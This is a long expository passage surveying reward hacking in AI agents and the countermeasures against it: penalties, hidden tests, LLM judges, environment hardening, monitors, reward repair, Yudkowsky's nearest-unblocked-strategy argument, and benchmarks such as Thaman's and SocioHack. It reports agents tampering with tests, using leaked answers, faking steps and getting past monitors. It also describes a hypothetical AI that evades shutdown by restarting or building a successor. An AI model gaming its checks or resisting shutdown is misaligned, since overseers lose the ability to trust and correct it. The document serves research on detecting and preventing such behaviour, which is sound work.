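The most direct change is a penalty term. The designers write a detector for the unwanted behaviour and subtract an amount λ from the reward whenever the detector fires. Suppose an exploit earns *G* more than legitimate work. The detector catches the exploit with probability *p* and wrongly flags legitimate work with probability *q*. The exploit stops paying when

(*p* − *q*)λ > *G*.

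If an exploit gains 3 points, and the detector catches 60 percent of exploits but also flags 10 percent of legitimate attempts, the penalty must exceed 6 points for legitimate attempts to score higher on average. Even a mediocre detector can be enough if it keeps catching the same share of exploits as the agent learns. A penalty has no effect on behaviour for which nobody has written a detector.

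Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, catch solutions tailored to the visible examples. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, one agent wrote special routines for the public test functions, and these failed the hidden tests. Reviewers found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent. Only eight of the 38 earned any reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero. However, the benchmark evaluates finished models, so it does not show what would happen if the same tests supplied the reward throughout training.

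A language model acting as a judge can catch exploits that pass every test. Reflection, an AI company, used one to train its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Whenever a submission passed the tests, the judge examined the code and the tests for signs of reward hacking, and the submission received zero reward if the judge detected an exploit.

Zero reward works as a penalty because the learning algorithm compares attempts within a group. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Each passing attempt is 0.5 above average, and training reinforces both equally. If the judge finds that one passing attempt copied its answer, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The legitimate attempt is now 0.75 above average and the copied one 0.25 below, so training discourages copying. Xiaomi's grader made this correction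 before the algorithm computed the averages.

Graders can also assess qualities that tests do not cover. Xiaomi's auditors found that models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened validation checks and made other changes only to pass the tests. Models trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise repairs. Grading used 12.7 percent of the compute for reinforcement learning on the larger model.

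### Changes to the environment

Environment hardening means closing loopholes in the tasks, tests and permissions used to train or evaluate an agent. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on several kinds of task at once, deleted leftover copies of the finished code and restored the original test files so that an agent's edits to the tests could not affect its score. On some tasks, Reflection's engineers at first ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, but they moved the grader to a separate one when this proved easy to exploit.

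Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. Xiaomi built a "hack agent" that tried the exploits its engineers already knew and searched for others. It found many that they had never seen in training. The engineers closed these loopholes and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and they repeated this until it could not exploit any of the environments. Reflection gave a similar agent a full list of known types of exploit and discarded every task that the agent managed to cheat on. Reflection could do this because it had started with several million tasks and needed only about one million good ones. A developer whose agent has to do one particular job would have to repair the task instead.

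Both companies kept checking for exploits during training. Reflection removed tasks in which new exploits appeared. Xiaomi regularly audited the agent's attempts, and the share that its grader confirmed as reward hacking stayed below 2 percent throughout the final run. That figure excludes any exploits the grader missed.

### Corrected examples

Xiaomi also changed what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Its engineers collected transcripts in which the model had taken a shortcut. The model then reviewed its faulty reasoning, rewrote the step where it had gone wrong and continued the task properly. The engineers added the corrected transcripts to the training data.

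An example can show the agent what to do when it notices a shortcut, even if it has never tried that response in training. Xiaomi's team found that the examples improved the model's behaviour, but it used them together with all the other measures, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the low rate of hacking in the final run.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit ordinary tasks and how much hardening helps. The agents could run commands and edit files in a sandbox, an isolated computer without network access. The main tasks fell into four families: building a data pipeline, finding the cause of a fault in a large log, making a program faster, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family had six steps, which the agents performed separately or in chains. Every task had a legitimate solution, and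 the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately, so an agent could get the right answer and still count as having cheated. A program recomputed the answers outside the sandbox, while fixed rules searched the logs for six kinds of exploit:

- using leaked answers or other information that is not part of the task
- tampering with the evaluation
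- skipping or faking required steps
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads or measures the output
- tailoring a solution to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

Faked or skipped steps were the most common kind of exploit, at 31 percent, followed by leaked information at 24 percent. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

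The table gives results for all 13 models. The hard versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
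| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exploit rates are weak evidence about the newest agents. Cheating also does not simply rise with ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but their exploit rates on standard tasks were 0 percent for Opus and 11.8 percent for o3.

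Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a design and initial training, so comparing them gives a closer look at the role of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited 0.6 percent of tasks (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero also had the higher rate in all four families, but the breakdown by family is less reliable. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit amounts to 1.7 percent, yet Thaman gives rates as low as 0.4 percent.

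Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed. V3's training included examples of good answers, which R1-Zero's lacked. Those examples may have discouraged cheating, which would explain part of the gap. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also cheated more often where reinforcement learning on reasoning dominated the later training, but those models differ in other ways too.

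Every model cheated more on the hard tasks, though the increase for models with rates near zero was too small to be statistically reliable on its own. A typical legitimate solution took 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when legitimate work becomes difficult compared with the available shortcuts.

Exploits were also more common in longer chains. The rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first one that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. This is plausible, but the design does not separate the effect of that check from the effect of a longer chain.

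Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. The original version followed common practice in public benchmarks and contained no deliberately planted loopholes.

| Measure | What it changes | Exploit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | Common practice | 6.5 |
| Randomised outputs | File names or codes differ in each copy of a task | 5.2 |
| Step verification | The agent has to show that it performed each step | 4.4 |
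| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1 |
| Protected grading | The grader runs outside the sandbox and rejects malformed answers | 3.8 |
| All four together | | 0.8 |

Together, the four measures cut the exploit rate by 87.7 percent, from 6.5 percent to about 0.8 percent. The success rate went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference well within chance. The combination did slightly better than expected, since the exploit rate would have fallen to about 1.3 percent if each measure had removed the same share of exploits as it did alone. The starting rate of 6.5 percent is higher than the 4.6 percent average for standard tasks in the first table, presumably because it covers a different mix of tasks.

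This is good evidence that hardening stops the exploits that current agents use. But Thaman did not train any agents in the hardened environment, so the experiment does not show what they would have learned there. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep improving it as models become more capable.

### How many tests accept wrong answers

A test hardened against interference may still accept bad work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Rajan used a language model to try to write code that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the code and compared its behaviour with that of the project's own solution on a range of inputs. A task counted as hackable if some code passed the tests but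 behaved differently from that solution.

Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8 percent over three runs. The hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and tests that look sound today may look worse when a better model attacks them.

These rates overstate how many tasks reward a real mistake, because some differences in behaviour are harmless. For the stronger attacker, in 21.8 percent of tasks the difference affected a case that the bug report described. The sample was also narrow, since all 49 tasks came from two projects.

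Rajan also checked data that other researchers had used to train a coding agent. The data included only transcripts whose code had passed the tests. Rajan ran the code from 873 of them, and 19.4 percent behaved differently from the correct solution on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these and judged that 6.9 percent of the 873 were wrong solutions. After a second model's review, 6.4 percent of the 873 were judged wrong by both models and 10.5 percent by at least one. No person labelled the cases.

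Opportunities to cheat are more common than actual cheating. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the attacker found 9 hackable tasks out of 112, but a language model reviewer judged only 12 of 1,344 passing solutions on the public leaderboard to be wrong.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the faults. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9 percent of those tests rejected the correct solution. A model acting as a judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Rajan therefore accepted a new test only if the correct solution passed it and the wrong one failed. This method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the training data.

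### Monitoring during training

Developers cannot test every task this thoroughly, so many monitor the agent while it learns. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The researchers trained a small language model on programming problems in which it could replace the tests with its own. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned 3 more. The monitor was either a language model acting as a judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

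When the researchers simply subtracted a penalty whenever the monitor fired, most runs still ended in reward hacking. To find out why, they built artificial monitors that knew the right answer but made random mistakes. At 90 percent accuracy and with a penalty of 3 points, an exploit was worth about 0.8 points (3.5 − 0.9 × 3), and a legitimate attempt with a 35 percent chance of success was worth about 1.25 (0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3).

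The artificial monitors did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because real monitors make systematic mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit during training. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work.

Adding easier problems reduced hacking, which fits Thaman's finding that agents cheat more when legitimate work is hard. Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other settings, one where a medical chatbot could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis and one where a model could pad biographies with false facts. Some of the redesigned monitors brought hacking back down to where it was before training.

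*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, kept updating the monitor it used to catch shortcuts while training a coding agent. The agent could still find published solutions after the engineers had closed the known leaks. Only 4.3 percent of attempts retrieved such material, but 72 percent of those passed the tests, compared with 60 percent overall. The monitor compared each attempt's commands, file edits and network use with a list of suspicious patterns and penalised any matches. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the engineers added the recurring ones to the list.

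On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed by a monitored shortcut fell from an average of 28.57 percent to 0.56 percent. The share it passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent, so the agent learned to solve more tasks legitimately as well as to avoid the shortcuts. The fall in shortcuts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same monitor supplied the penalties and measured the outcome, and it would have counted any shortcut missing from its list as a legitimate pass.

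The team also had to replace a judge that graded web pages from their code and screenshots, because models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. The new system clicks through the finished page in a browser and grades what happens. After the change, the length of the code stayed stable.

### Repairing a reward function automatically

In all these cases, engineers decide what to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair, that does part of this work. It keeps the designers' proxy reward and learns a correction *g* to add to it:

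repaired reward = proxy reward + *g*.

The algorithm trains an agent on the current reward and collects some of its attempts. It pairs them with attempts by a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour, and asks a person which attempt in each pair is better. It then adjusts *g* to fit the answers and trains the agent again. The method assumes that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

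1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the total repaired reward of an attempt. Equal totals give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent.

In the boat race, circling in the lagoon earns more reward than finishing the course, but a person prefers the boat that finishes. The algorithm could match that preference by raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling. It is biased towards lowering the reward for circling, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It is also biased against changing the proxy reward where it already agrees with the person's preferences. Both biases weaken over time, so enough feedback can override them.

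The researchers tested the method on four tasks with flawed proxies: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the tomato-watering gridworld. In the traffic task, the controller kept average speed high by blocking a motorway ramp. After two rounds of correction, the repaired reward produced better behaviour than every rival method on three tasks and matched the best on traffic control. One rival method, learning a reward from scratch, needed many more comparisons.

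The researchers also proved that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people's answers contain no mistakes and cover every pair of attempts, among other conditions that real use would not meet. The experiments used simulated answers, computed from the true reward. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained an agent on the repaired reward for longer, so a repair may not last.

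### The case for patching

Case-by-case fixes are cheap. Rajan's attacks and checks on the 49 programming tasks cost $14.36 in language model fees, or about 29 cents a task. Human repair costs more but is still affordable. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 hours of engineering work repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. Rajan's attacker could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

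Individual fixes are easy to test. An engineer can run the old exploit in the new environment to see whether it still earns reward, then run a correct solution to check that it still passes. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether an agent has learned the intended objective. Each fix also gives developers something they can reuse on the next agent, such as a new test or an entry in a list of known exploits.

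The fixes work well against known exploits and need not make agents less useful. Thaman's hardening removed seven in eight exploits without measurably reducing performance, and the Qwen Team's agent solved more tasks legitimately when its monitor was on. Developers have a commercial reason to make these fixes, because an agent that learns to cheat in training does not learn the skill they are paying for.

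Many patches prevent more than the failure that prompted them. Cutting off network access blocks every online source of answers, including those no agent has tried. Moving the grader out of the agent's environment prevents many kinds of tampering. Patching can still be useful despite Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable proxies, because developers need to stop only the exploits their agents actually find.

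Supporters of this approach do not have to claim that the work will ever be finished. *The Verification Horizon* presents reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimising an imperfect objective for long enough. The Qwen Team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their tests and monitors as agents improve, much as software companies keep issuing security updates. This can work as long as developers discover each new exploit before it does serious harm. In training, they can discover many exploits late, because a failure there usually just wastes some computing time and damages a model.

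## Why blocking one strategy leads to the next

Patching can keep up with an agent only if the exploits run out or new ones appear slowly enough for developers to find them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, argued that neither condition will hold for capable agents in complicated settings. When developers forbid an agent's preferred bad strategy, the agent tends to adopt a slightly different one with much the same effect. Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy, in an entry of the same name on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

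### The argument

Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest value of *U*, a function that gives every option a number. It picks *X*, which its designers dislike. They define a forbidden set *B* that contains *X* and penalise everything in it, so the agent now maximises

*U*′(*x*) = *U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is a large number for options in *B* and zero for all others. The new choice, *X*′, is whichever option outside *B* has the highest *U*. The penalty leaves the ranking of those options unchanged. *X* scored well because of certain features, and the options most like it share nearly all of them. *X*′ is therefore likely to be a close relative of *X* that lacks the feature by which the designers defined *B*.

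The agent will fall back on good behaviour, as the designers hoped, only if that behaviour scores higher than every other option outside *B*, including the ones nobody has thought of.

Yudkowsky describes an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As its programmers make it more capable, it understands the world better and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. They then penalise the broad category of forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to have a separate machine do it. Later it plans to pay humans to do it, and after that to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily.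 Once the programmers have penalised persuasion too, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and the problem seems solved. But it keeps growing more capable until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The programmers in this story are not especially careless. Their patches get broader each time, from one drug to a list to a category, but each new plan the AI makes changes only what the latest patch addressed: the substance, who administers it, or whether people consent. The AI's spells of good behaviour are also poor evidence that the programmers have fixed its goal, because it helps landladies whenever it knows of no better option that the patches allow.

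The story gives the programmers the advantage of seeing each plan before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky grants that even the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections. But he would not want to rely on this, and he objects to the whole approach of maximising happiness while ruling out a list of bad methods.

### A worked example

The same thing can happen with an ordinary proxy reward. Suppose a customer-service agent earns one point for each ticket it closes in a day, while the true value of its work, measured in the same points, is how much it helps the customers.

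| Policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket without replying | 95 | −40 |
| Send everyone the same reply, then close the ticket | 90 | −30 |
| Refer everyone to another department, then close the ticket | 80 | −20 |
| Solve the easy problems and close the rest as duplicates | 70 | 10 |
| Solve every problem it takes on | 60 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent begins by closing tickets without replying. When the designers penalise this, it sends everyone the same reply. When they penalise identical replies, it makes needless referrals, and when they penalise those, it falsely marks tickets as duplicates. After a fourth patch penalises false duplicates, the best remaining policy is to solve the problems, and the true value has risen from −40 to 60.

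The designers then upgrade to a more capable model, which can write each customer a plausible personal answer without checking whether it is correct. This strategy closes 88 tickets a day, but its true value is −50 because customers act on the bad advice. None of the four patches covers it, so the agent adopts it, and the customers are worse off than before the first patch. Anyone who watched only the proxy reward would see an improvement from 60 to 88.

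An upgrade can also make honest work more rewarding. If the new model could properly solve 90 problems a day, the honest policy would earn the most reward without a fifth patch. The failure returns only if the best unblocked exploit earns more than the best legitimate policy, and Yudkowsky's argument does not establish that it will. Thaman's finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks suggests that the difficulty of the legitimate work matters a great deal.

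However, the more options an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is an exploit the designers haven't blocked. Suppose an upgrade gives the agent 1,000 new options, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being an unpatched exploit that yields more reward than honest work. The chance of at least one such exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 new options, it is over 99 percent. The designers have to block every such exploit because the agent needs to find only one.

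### When patching finishes

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur under three conditions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or some other search is at work that would arrive at *X*′ for the same reason that it arrived at *X*.
- The domain is rich, meaning that *X* has too many relatives for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
- The designers have no exact specification of what they value in that domain.

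Designers can avoid endless patching if the domain is not rich or if they can state the goal exactly. In tic-tac-toe, which is not a rich domain, designers who forbid an agent to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none has the same strategic role. Chess is rich, but programmers can state exactly which final positions count as a win, so a program that searches for wins can play well without endless patches. Yudkowsky contrasts such a program with an imaginary early one that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

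A single patch is sometimes enough, even in a complicated environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play *Pokémon Red* with a reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. It stopped in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. The programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The cause was obvious, and once the animations no longer earned reward, exploring was the best way to get it.

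A team of agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* was harder to fix. They earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

A patch may also create new exploits. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It exploited a rule about swapping damaged warships with ships in reserve so effectively that the organisers changed the rule. Lenat reported that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new exploit was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it didn't slow down the fleet.

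### Two sources of patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to move it elsewhere rather than solve it. Such a problem may still be solvable. Arbital attributes most alleged cases to one of two sources.

One cause of this pattern is a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning one that helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on is an example, since an agent can achieve very little when it is off. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI that can modify itself. The AI deletes the function, so they penalise deleting it or preventing it from working. The AI then allows the shutdown but arranges to restart afterwards. When they penalise operating after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is technically off. Each penalty blocks one way of continuing but doesn't remove the AI's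 reason to continue, which formal work on corrigibility tries to do.

The other source is the complexity of what people value. Yudkowsky compares it to the word "poisonous", which is a single idea to a person but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. "Do this, but not in some weird, worthless way" likewise feels simple because people already know what they consider worthless. One such instruction would exclude every bad strategy if an agent had that concept in full, but an agent without it will still have most of those strategies open after a handful of prohibitions.

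Replacing the goal instead of adding prohibitions has the same problem. In another of Arbital's examples, programmers who want an AI to do good ask it to increase smiling, and it proposes forcing people's faces into smiles. They change the goal to producing the brain states that usually cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They rule out artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes with the same effect. They ask for events that naturally cause happiness, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. The outcome that maximises a simple goal is usually different from the one that maximises the complicated goal it stands for, so each revision just leads to a different failure.

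Arbital cites a precedent from early AI research, when researchers tried to capture everyday reasoning in formal logic. They wanted a program to infer a burglar from a ringing alarm, but to withdraw that inference if it learned of an earthquake, which can also set off alarms. Their systems needed one special case after another. Causal models later represented the whole pattern compactly, without the special cases.

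This history is encouraging for those who want a general solution, because it shows that endless patching can be a sign of using the wrong method. Arbital is less encouraging about values, which may have no comparably simple structure. Getting one aspect of a goal right does not make the others right. Arbital therefore predicts that whatever developers patch until it works at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

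Language models weaken part of this argument because they learn a usable concept of poison from text, so nobody has to define it by hand. But an agent may have the concept without acting on it, and a reward that doesn't penalise poisoning gives it no reason to avoid poisoning anyone.

### Will anyone build such an agent?

Replying to Yudkowsky in the comments on the article, Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something, with ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions, "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He argued that if people cannot explicitly define what they want, they will have to build a system that does not maximise an explicitly defined goal. He expected reasonable developers to work on such designs, or on ones with subtler flaws.

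Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would. Christiano favoured approval-directed agents, which take the actions an overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that these too would be maximisers once somebody worked out the design in detail.

Developers now do something close to what Christiano thought unlikely, at least during training. The training in *The Verification Horizon* uses tests as a proxy reward and adds ad hoc penalties for a growing list of shortcuts. The finished agent may not maximise that reward, just as the CoinRun agent did not pursue the coin.

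But Yudkowsky's first condition also covers other kinds of search, including training. An exploit similar to a penalised one may score very well, and training will then reinforce it if the agent happens to try it. His argument can therefore apply to training even if Christiano is right about the agents it produces.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed using patches as examples for an agent to learn from. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase, and they add a rule about blue vases. The robot could infer from what these two patches have in common that it should not break vases, without waiting for a rule about every colour. Some learning is necessary anyway, because even the first rule requires the robot to recognise a white vase in any place and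 light.

Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied patches, an agent might infer even restrictions quite unlike any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the agent would instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

Yudkowsky doubts that a set of labelled examples could cover everything that matters. The vase example makes the task look easier than it is, because the intended rule, "don't break vases", is simpler than a list of colours. In other cases, the unintended rule may be simpler. For example, if people deliver reward by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" fits all the data and is much simpler than an account of what those people value.

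### Closing two exploits out of three

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what a model does when its trainers close some exploits and leave another open. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests that allowed three kinds of exploit. When about 40 percent of its answers were exploits, they made several copies of the model and continued to train each on a different reward, without telling the models about the change.

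In three of the copies, the researchers closed two of the three kinds of exploit. Sixty training steps later, 49 to 61 percent of answers used the kind left open, which accounted for 85 to 91 percent of each copy's exploits. With all three kinds open, the rate of exploits levelled off near 65 percent, so closing two of them made little difference to how often the model cheated.

Another copy trained on complete tests, and its rate of exploits fell to 3 percent. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The rate reached 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. The complete tests had reduced the model's cheating without removing what it had learned about how to cheat. This is a reason to keep old patches in place even after an agent seems to have stopped cheating.

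Beigi and colleagues knew all three exploits in advance and deliberately left one open. Their experiment shows that training moves a model to an exploit that still earns reward, but not how often real environments contain such an exploit.

### SocioHack

Yudkowsky notes that people also look for the nearest unblocked strategy. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, its replacement often barely complies with the new law. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a benchmark built around this similarity between laws and reward functions. Of its 72 simulated rule systems, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

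A language model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, then writes a plan that should score well. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, matches the plan to a fixed list of actions, estimates their consequences from a written description of the system, and calculates a score. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Other plans get more reward the higher they rank, plus a bonus if they beat the best score so far. After each round, Gemini-3-flash writes a patch for every exploit that succeeded. A normal run has ten rounds of six plans each.

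On the real regulations, the trained model's plans exploited an average of 61.25 percent of the loopholes that the authorities later closed. But an untrained model that wrote 60 plans without seeing any new patches found 53.75 percent, which weakens this result as evidence about patching. In the invented worlds, the untrained model found 60.60 percent and the trained one 52.10 percent. The real loopholes are also publicly documented, so the model's training data may have described them.

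In a third method, an untrained model saw a growing list of patches while its network stayed the same, and it found only 42.81 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that training, rather than patches alone, pushes a model towards new loopholes. This fits the idea that the training process searches for the next unblocked strategy.

Harsher penalties did little to help. The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria, such as points lost for a suspended account, by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes, because a plan that avoids the penalised outcome loses nothing when the penalty goes up.

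To see whether the loopholes would run out, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
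| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Overall, the model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. But in three of the five systems the best score came within the first 12 rounds, and by the last round hardly any plans passed. The patches reduced what the model gained from exploiting loopholes. There may also have been so many patches by then that few plans of any kind could satisfy them all.

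Many of the later plans kept the old exploit and changed only its presentation, so that it appeared to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that the patches often described an exploit's visible result but not the mechanism behind it. The results therefore partly reflect poor patches. Human regulators might write better ones, but real regulations have also left loopholes. In the drug-patent system, the model's discoveries followed the order of actual reforms. It first found a loophole that the US Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and finally practices that Congress has debated but not banned.

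All these results depend on simulated outcomes and on the judgement of language models. Gemini-3-flash computes the scores, writes the patches and judges whether a plan exploits the same loophole as a real amendment. Human annotators checked 100 of these loophole judgements and agreed with 93. They agreed less often with the actions it listed for each plan, and at least one of two annotators rejected the list for 12 of 64 plans.

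The trained model might also have been exploiting the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than chance, which they take as evidence that it was not targeting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is limited, because a model can learn through trial and error to exploit a scorer that it cannot describe or predict. The researchers present their findings as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real-world harm.

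### Blocked routes in commercial training

Developers of coding agents have seen the same pattern outside simulations. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that trained on real bugs whose published fixes it could sometimes find. The engineers removed the known leaks before training, but as the agent became more capable, it found other ways to reach the fixes. They did not want to cut off network access completely, because the agent needed it for legitimate work such as installing software, so they wrote a rule that blocked a whole class of requests and returned a message explaining why. When they inspected the agent's later attempts by hand, they found the cheating had effectively stopped.

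A single well-chosen patch thus ended a series of exploits, at least for that agent. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem, with four different routes to the same source code. The fix was to hide the project's history and allow connections only to approved services. Limiting connections this way also blocks network routes that nobody has identified.

Closing the known leaks was less effective for the model in *The Verification Horizon*, which could still benefit from looking up published solutions. It searched the project's history in 21 percent of its attempts, but this no longer helped, as those attempts passed the tests slightly less often than average. It interfered with the evaluation program in 8 percent, and those did much worse than average. The Qwen Team concluded that engineers cannot remove shortcuts such as looking up solutions just by hardening the environment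 beforehand, because which shortcuts appear depends on how the agent decides to look for information.

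## Whether training against known failures prevents unknown ones

Armstrong hoped that an agent could infer a general rule from several patches, as with the robot and the vases. How much a patch prevents depends on whether agents do this. Suppose developers penalise a coding agent for copying published fixes. If it learns not to pass off other people's work as its own, it will also ignore a leaked answer key. But it may learn only to stay out of the project's history, which would make the patch narrower than it looks. The agent will avoid the penalised exploit either way, so developers cannot tell from that which lesson it learned.

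### Holding out families of exploits

Developers can check whether training against known failures prevents unknown ones by testing the agent on exploits left out of its training. They sort known exploits into families, such as tampering with tests, using leaked answers and flattering a judge, then train the agent against some families and measure how often it uses exploits from the others. They need to leave out whole families because two ways of tampering with a test file are so alike that an agent trained against one could learn to avoid both and still use leaked answers.

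The test also needs a control, a second copy of the agent that gets the same amount of training without the patches. Suppose training against two families cuts the exploit rate from 40 to 4 percent on those families and from 40 to 31 percent on a third, while the control stays at 40 percent on all three. The patches would then have removed 90 percent of the cheating in the two known families but only about 23 percent in the unseen one.

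A low exploit rate may also mean that the agent has not worked out how to cheat. Asking it outright to look for exploits helps to separate ability from inclination. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment that does this. The group assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and paired each type with a flawed checker that it could fool. A secure checker showed whether the code worked.

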